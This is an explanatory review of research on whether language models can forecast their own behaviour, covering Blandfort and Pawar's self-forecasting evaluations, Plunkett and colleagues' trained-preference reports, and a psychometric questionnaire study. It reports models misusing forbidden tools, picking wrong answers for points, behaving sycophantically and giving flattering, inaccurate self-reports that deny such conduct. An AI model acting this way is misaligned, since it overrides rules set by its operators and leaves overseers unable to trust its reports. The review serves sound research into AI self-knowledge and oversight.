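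Even a perfect forecaster would fall short of a correlation of 1, because the measured rates are estimates. If a model's true rate for a subject is 30 percent, a measurement based on 20 questions has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Blandfort and Pawar simulated repeat measurements to estimate reliability, or how well two sets of results would agree. They used the square root of the reliability as the noise ceiling, the highest correlation a perfect forecaster could expect. For example, a reliability of 0.64 gives a ceiling of 0.8. They left out cases where the reliability was below 0.5.

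### Different ways of asking

Blandfort and Pawar used one set of conditions to choose the best settings for each method, then scored each method once on another set. The table shows correlations averaged across models and evaluations.

| Who or what makes the forecast | Information supplied | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | A description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, choosing which of two situations would more often lead it to act | Descriptions of both | 0.22 |
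| The model, about itself | Its own measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test items | 0.24 |
| An outside analyst (Claude Sonnet 4) | The model's measured rates in other conditions | 0.28 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general | The exact test items | 0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself, averaged | The exact test items | 0.35 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | No question to any model | 0.53 |

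The forced choice between two situations was the improvement that took the least extra work, and it helped most where models answered the plain question with a flat denial. In the forbidden-tool evaluation, every model reported that it would misuse the tool 0 percent of the time in every condition, so the plain question scored zero, while the forced choice scored 0.21. A model can pick the riskier of two situations without reporting any particular rate of misbehaviour.

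Other attempts to get past the denials mostly failed. One used a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects, in which the model gave only the number of behaviours on a list that it would engage in. The researchers then compared its counts for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour. The resulting forecasts had a correlation of 0.00 with behaviour. Another attempt rewrote the question in slang and added a reassurance that models do this all the time. This raised one model's score on the forbidden-tool evaluation to 0.47 but did not help with the others.

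Describing the measurement procedure to models did not help either, unless they also saw the test items. It lowered the correlation by 0.06 compared with the plain question and made some denials stronger. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average forecast of how often it would pick a wrong answer for points fell from 75 percent to 0 once the description stated what the behaviour was.

The forecasts were already consistent, with reliabilities of 0.8 to 0.95, so asking the same question more often would have made little difference. Even with the exact test items, the typical forecast reached only 27 percent of its noise ceiling.

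### Knowledge of one model or of assistants in general

The rise from 0.04 to 0.24 could come from access to the test questions rather than from better self-knowledge. A model that can read the questions can see which ones are hard or ambiguous and guess that any assistant would be easier to sway on those, without knowing anything about itself in particular.

To test whether asking a model about itself improves predictions of its behaviour, Blandfort and Pawar kept the information the same and changed whom the question was about. The model's answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its behaviour slightly better than its answers about itself (0.28 against 0.24), though the difference was within the range of chance. Supplying the test items had helped, but asking the model about itself added nothing further.

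Other models' answers about themselves had a still higher correlation, at 0.35. Part of that lead probably comes from averaging, which cancels out some individual errors. A fairer test compares a single model's answers with its own behaviour and with that of each other model. The average correlation was 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. If the answers had drawn on substantial self-knowledge, the first figure should have been clearly higher.

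The outside analyst's result needs a similar check, because Claude Sonnet 4 may simply have been better at forecasting than some of the models it was compared with. Blandfort and Pawar had each of the six smaller models read the records of all six and forecast the remaining results. Models scored 0.24 with their own records and 0.25 with those of other models. Records of past behaviour are useful for forecasting, but they seem equally useful to any model that reads them.

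These comparisons could fail to find self-knowledge because the models all behave alike, leaving nothing individual to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour was its own:

individual share = 1 − (r/c)²

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of other models' rates, and *c* is the noise ceiling. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, the share is about 0.56. The share was about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules. It was only about 0.04 for factual accuracy, because models find the same subjects hard, so a failure to show self-knowledge about factual accuracy means little.

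On that evaluation, models given the exact items predicted themselves better than they predicted agents in general, with correlations of 0.11 and −0.09 respectively. But each of those correlations rests on only seven conditions, and the averaged self-forecasts of other models scored 0.24. The best hint of self-knowledge is that a model's forecasts from the exact items still had a correlation of 0.12 with its behaviour after Blandfort and Pawar removed everything that the average behaviour of other models could explain. Most of this remaining correlation came from the bias and sycophancy evaluations. It could reflect a small amount of self-knowledge, or the model may have read the questions in a way that happened to pick up something the average had missed.

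Models that had predicted themselves well on other tasks also showed no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy. Binder and colleagues, whose trained models predicted their own short answers better than other models could, trained Llama 70B to predict whether it would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" It was right 74.5 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. GPT-4o, trained on the same record of Llama's behaviour, was right 76.5 percent of the time. Llama's predictions were accurate enough to be useful, but another model could match them by learning from the same record.

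### The flattering bias

Asking a model about itself did change how high or low its forecasts were. On the six evaluations where a high rate meant misbehaviour, models' forecasts from a plain description were 15 percentage points lower when the question was about themselves than when it was about AI agents in general. With the exact test items, the gap was 9 points. On factual accuracy, where a high rate is good, asking about the model itself raised forecasts from a plain description by 7 points. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is more exploratory than their main comparisons.

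A flattering answer can be the more accurate one. On the evaluation that offered points for picking a wrong answer, the plain self-forecasts were only 2 points too low on average, while the forecasts for agents in general were 31 points too high. That evaluation also had the largest gap between the two kinds of forecast. On the forbidden-tool evaluation, both kinds were far too low, by 42 points for the model itself and 35 for agents in general.

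The wording of the question may explain part of the bias. When the six smaller models forecast their own rates from a description, 72 percent of their answers were exactly zero. When Blandfort and Pawar changed only the subject of the final question to AI agents in general, the share fell to 49 percent. The models seem to have treated the general question as a request for an estimate and "Would you?" as a request for a policy, and even a sensible policy is a poor forecast of how often a model will break it.

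Sometimes such a denial is true. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 took no harmful action in 20 attempts at each of the 24 conditions that tested for blackmail, corporate espionage or letting someone die. A correlation can't be calculated for a model whose rate is always zero, so Blandfort and Pawar excluded these cases, and the average of 0.04 doesn't account for correct denials. But a denial still didn't help tell models apart. In the forbidden-tool evaluation, GPT-5.5 never misused the tool and several other models often did, yet they all gave the same answer.

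### Frontier models, with and without reasoning

Larger models were not detectably better at describing themselves. Blandfort and Pawar compared frontier models with smaller ones on the four evaluations that used short text exchanges and gave usable results across the range of models. The frontier models' plain self-reports scored 0.02 higher, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, which is too wide to exclude a modest benefit from scale. With the exact items, the frontier models scored 0.36 and the smaller ones 0.32.

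Reasoning improved the frontier models' forecasts about agents in general at least as much as their forecasts about themselves. With the exact items, the average score rose from 0.21 to 0.33 for self-forecasts and from 0.17 to 0.34 for general forecasts when these were compared with the same models' behaviour.

Switching reasoning on also changed the behaviour that the researchers were measuring. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to answer a question about tool misuse with reasoning off, but answered it with reasoning on. A self-report from one mode may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour in the other.

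### Accurate reports of trained preferences

The strongest positive results come from asking models to report preferences that researchers have given them. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Self-Interpretability*, using new preferences whose exact values they knew.

They invented 100 decision-makers, using names such as Macbeth and Thor, and gave each one a single type of decision. Macbeth always chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options in each type of decision differed on five attributes, such as a condo's size or ceiling height. Each attribute had a random weight *w* between −100 and 100, and the decision-maker chose the option with the higher total:

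score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Each *a* is the option's value on one attribute, converted to a common scale. In an invented example with two attributes, suppose ceiling height has a weight of 60 and size has a weight of −20. A condo that rates 0.9 for height and 0.8 for size scores 54 − 16 = 38. One that rates 0.5 for height and 0.1 for size scores 30 − 2 = 28, so this buyer chooses the first condo. Because the weights were random, a buyer was as likely to want a small condo with low ceilings as a large one with high ceilings.

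Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, or 5,000 in all. The training examples showed the options and the choice but never the weights. The researchers then had the models make new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights they were using. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, so the training had largely worked.

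In separate contexts, the researchers showed each model pairs of options and asked how heavily it was weighting each attribute. They did not let it state a choice, so it had no choices of its own to read. They asked ten times for each decision-maker and averaged the answers. The reported weights correlated with the weights the model was using at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Reports from versions of the models without the training correlated with those weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos and refrigerators could not have produced the result.

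Further training made the reports more accurate. Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on the correct weights for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The correlations between reported and actual weights rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation researchers have observed in people is about 0.80.

Training on reports also made the models' reports more accurate for preferences that the researchers had not trained. The researchers introduced 100 new decision-makers with new types of decision, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal, and let the models decide what each would prefer. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o, and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

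Some of this improvement may come from learning how to use the scale. A model that tends to choose quieter options should report a negative weight for noise, but it might report a high positive one because noise strongly affects its decisions. Correct examples would fix this mistake for every type of decision, including types absent from the examples. Scoring the sizes of the weights separately from their signs would show how much of the improvement this explains.

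Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that their models introspect. Training on the choices might have taught a model both to prefer high ceilings and to describe itself as preferring them, without the description depending on the preference. Such a report would still be accurate, and would still reveal a preference that nobody had described to the model.

### Questions about a specific intention

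The quality of a self-report depends partly on how specific the question is. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* compared two kinds of questionnaire on eleven models. One measured broad personality traits, with items such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious". The other followed the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts actions from people's attitudes and intentions towards a particular act in a particular setting. Its counterpart to that item asked whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a specific card game.

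In the study's four tasks, the models played a card game that rewarded some risk, reconsidered a moral judgement after hearing an opposing opinion, rated and re-rated their confidence in factual answers, and took a word test for implicit bias. Each specific questionnaire asked about one of two policies, such as using independent judgement or deferring when uncertain. The researchers varied the temperature, random seed and system prompt, and measured whether each model's behaviour followed its reports from one run to the next.

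When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the broad traits barely predicted the model's behaviour on the first three tasks, with correlations of at most 0.07. The table shows the results for the specific questions, which are about the model's intention, except in the confidence task, where they are about its attitude to the policy.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
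|---|---|---|
| Confidence in factual answers | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving in to an opposing opinion | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The specific questions had a built-in advantage because they named a policy and the score measured how closely the model followed it. They could also act as instructions, since models that had just described themselves as independent were less sycophantic only while that description stayed in the context. The correlation of 0.47 therefore shows that the questionnaire influenced the behaviour, but it is weak evidence of how the model would have behaved without the questionnaire.

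The confidence task provides the strongest evidence of a real link between self-reports and behaviour, since most of the correlation remained in a new conversation. The average correlation there was 0.53, but models differed widely. Three (Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-235B and Claude Haiku 4.5) had correlations of 0.86 or more, while seven of the others had 0.15 or less. Across all the tasks, only Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 4.5 kept a clearly positive link between what they reported and what they did in separate conversations.

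On the implicit-bias test, stronger reported intentions to avoid bias correlated with more stereotyped answers. Blandfort and Pawar found a similar pattern in their sycophancy evaluation, where some models rated themselves strongest in the subjects where they gave in most. A self-report that is consistently the opposite of the behaviour is still informative, but researchers have to measure the behaviour before they can know to reverse the report.

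Giving the models personas with a background and personality generally made their self-reports more consistent between conversations, but it did not restore the link with behaviour in any model that had lost it. In the confidence task, the personas weakened the correlation between self-reports and behaviour in separate conversations from 0.53 to 0.38. A detailed persona may therefore make a chatbot's account of its character more stable without making the chatbot act accordingly.

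Asking a model what it intends to do in a specific task is a better way to start predicting its behaviour than asking about its personality. The behaviour has to be measured in a separate conversation, because answering the question may lead the model to act in line with its answer.

### How the positive and negative results can both hold

Plunkett and colleagues asked whether reports were accurate, and Blandfort and Pawar also asked whether they were more accurate than an outsider's. A model's reports can be accurate without being more accurate than an outsider's. In the condo experiment, the outsiders were untrained models that had never seen the choices. An outsider with the same 5,000 examples might have recovered the weights just as well, since the researchers could estimate weights from 50 choices per decision-maker. Training a second model on those examples and asking it to report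 the first model's weights would test for privileged access.

General knowledge was also less useful in the study with random weights. The model could not guess those weights from what buyers usually want, so an accurate report had to come from something it had learned in training. A model asked about its own sycophancy can instead answer from general knowledge of how assistants behave. That answer is often roughly right, and the model may give it even if the network contains better information about itself.

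The models also had to report different kinds of facts. A model comparing two condos must apply its weights as it compares them, so they affect the computation that also produces the report. Nothing comparable happens when a model reads a description of chemistry questions and estimates how often it would abandon a correct answer. To work out that rate, it would have to go through many questions and many reactions to a user's objections, then combine the results. This explanation extends Blandfort and Pawar's suggestion that a single forward pass contains the next answer but not a long-run rate. Neither study tested that suggestion inside a model.

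Developers have also had little reason to train models to deny liking high ceilings, whereas safety training often teaches models to say that they would not lie or misuse a tool. A condo buyer's weights may therefore be easier to report for reasons unrelated to introspection. Repeating the experiment with random weights on how much an adviser values its own commission over a client's interests, for example, would show how far accuracy falls when the truth is unflattering.

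The two studies' findings on training are easier to reconcile, because in both, models got better at the kind of report they had practised. Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of how often they themselves said yes to various kinds of question. The models then predicted, for 40 unfamiliar categories, how much more readily they would endorse a behaviour when endorsing it meant saying "yes" rather than "no". The correlation between predicted and measured behaviour rose from 0.76 to 0.95 for Gemma-4-31B and from −0.17 to 0.72 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But the training did not bring a general improvement on evaluations such as sycophancy and tool misuse. The gains that Plunkett and colleagues found also stayed close to the training task, carrying over from one set of attribute weights to another.

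Training a model on self-reports can also change the behaviour it is learning to describe. After one round of training, Llama-3.3-70B's answers had changed so much that its reports partly described how it had behaved before training. Researchers therefore have to measure the model's behaviour again before they score its reports.

Neither study ran the test needed to tell whether the condo reports count as introspection. A researcher could find the activations that carry a trained preference, such as the weight on ceiling height, and change them while the model compares two condos. If the choices shifted but the reported weight stayed the same, the model would be repeating a description it had learned alongside the preference. If both shifted together while reports about the other attributes stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the report depends on the preference itself.
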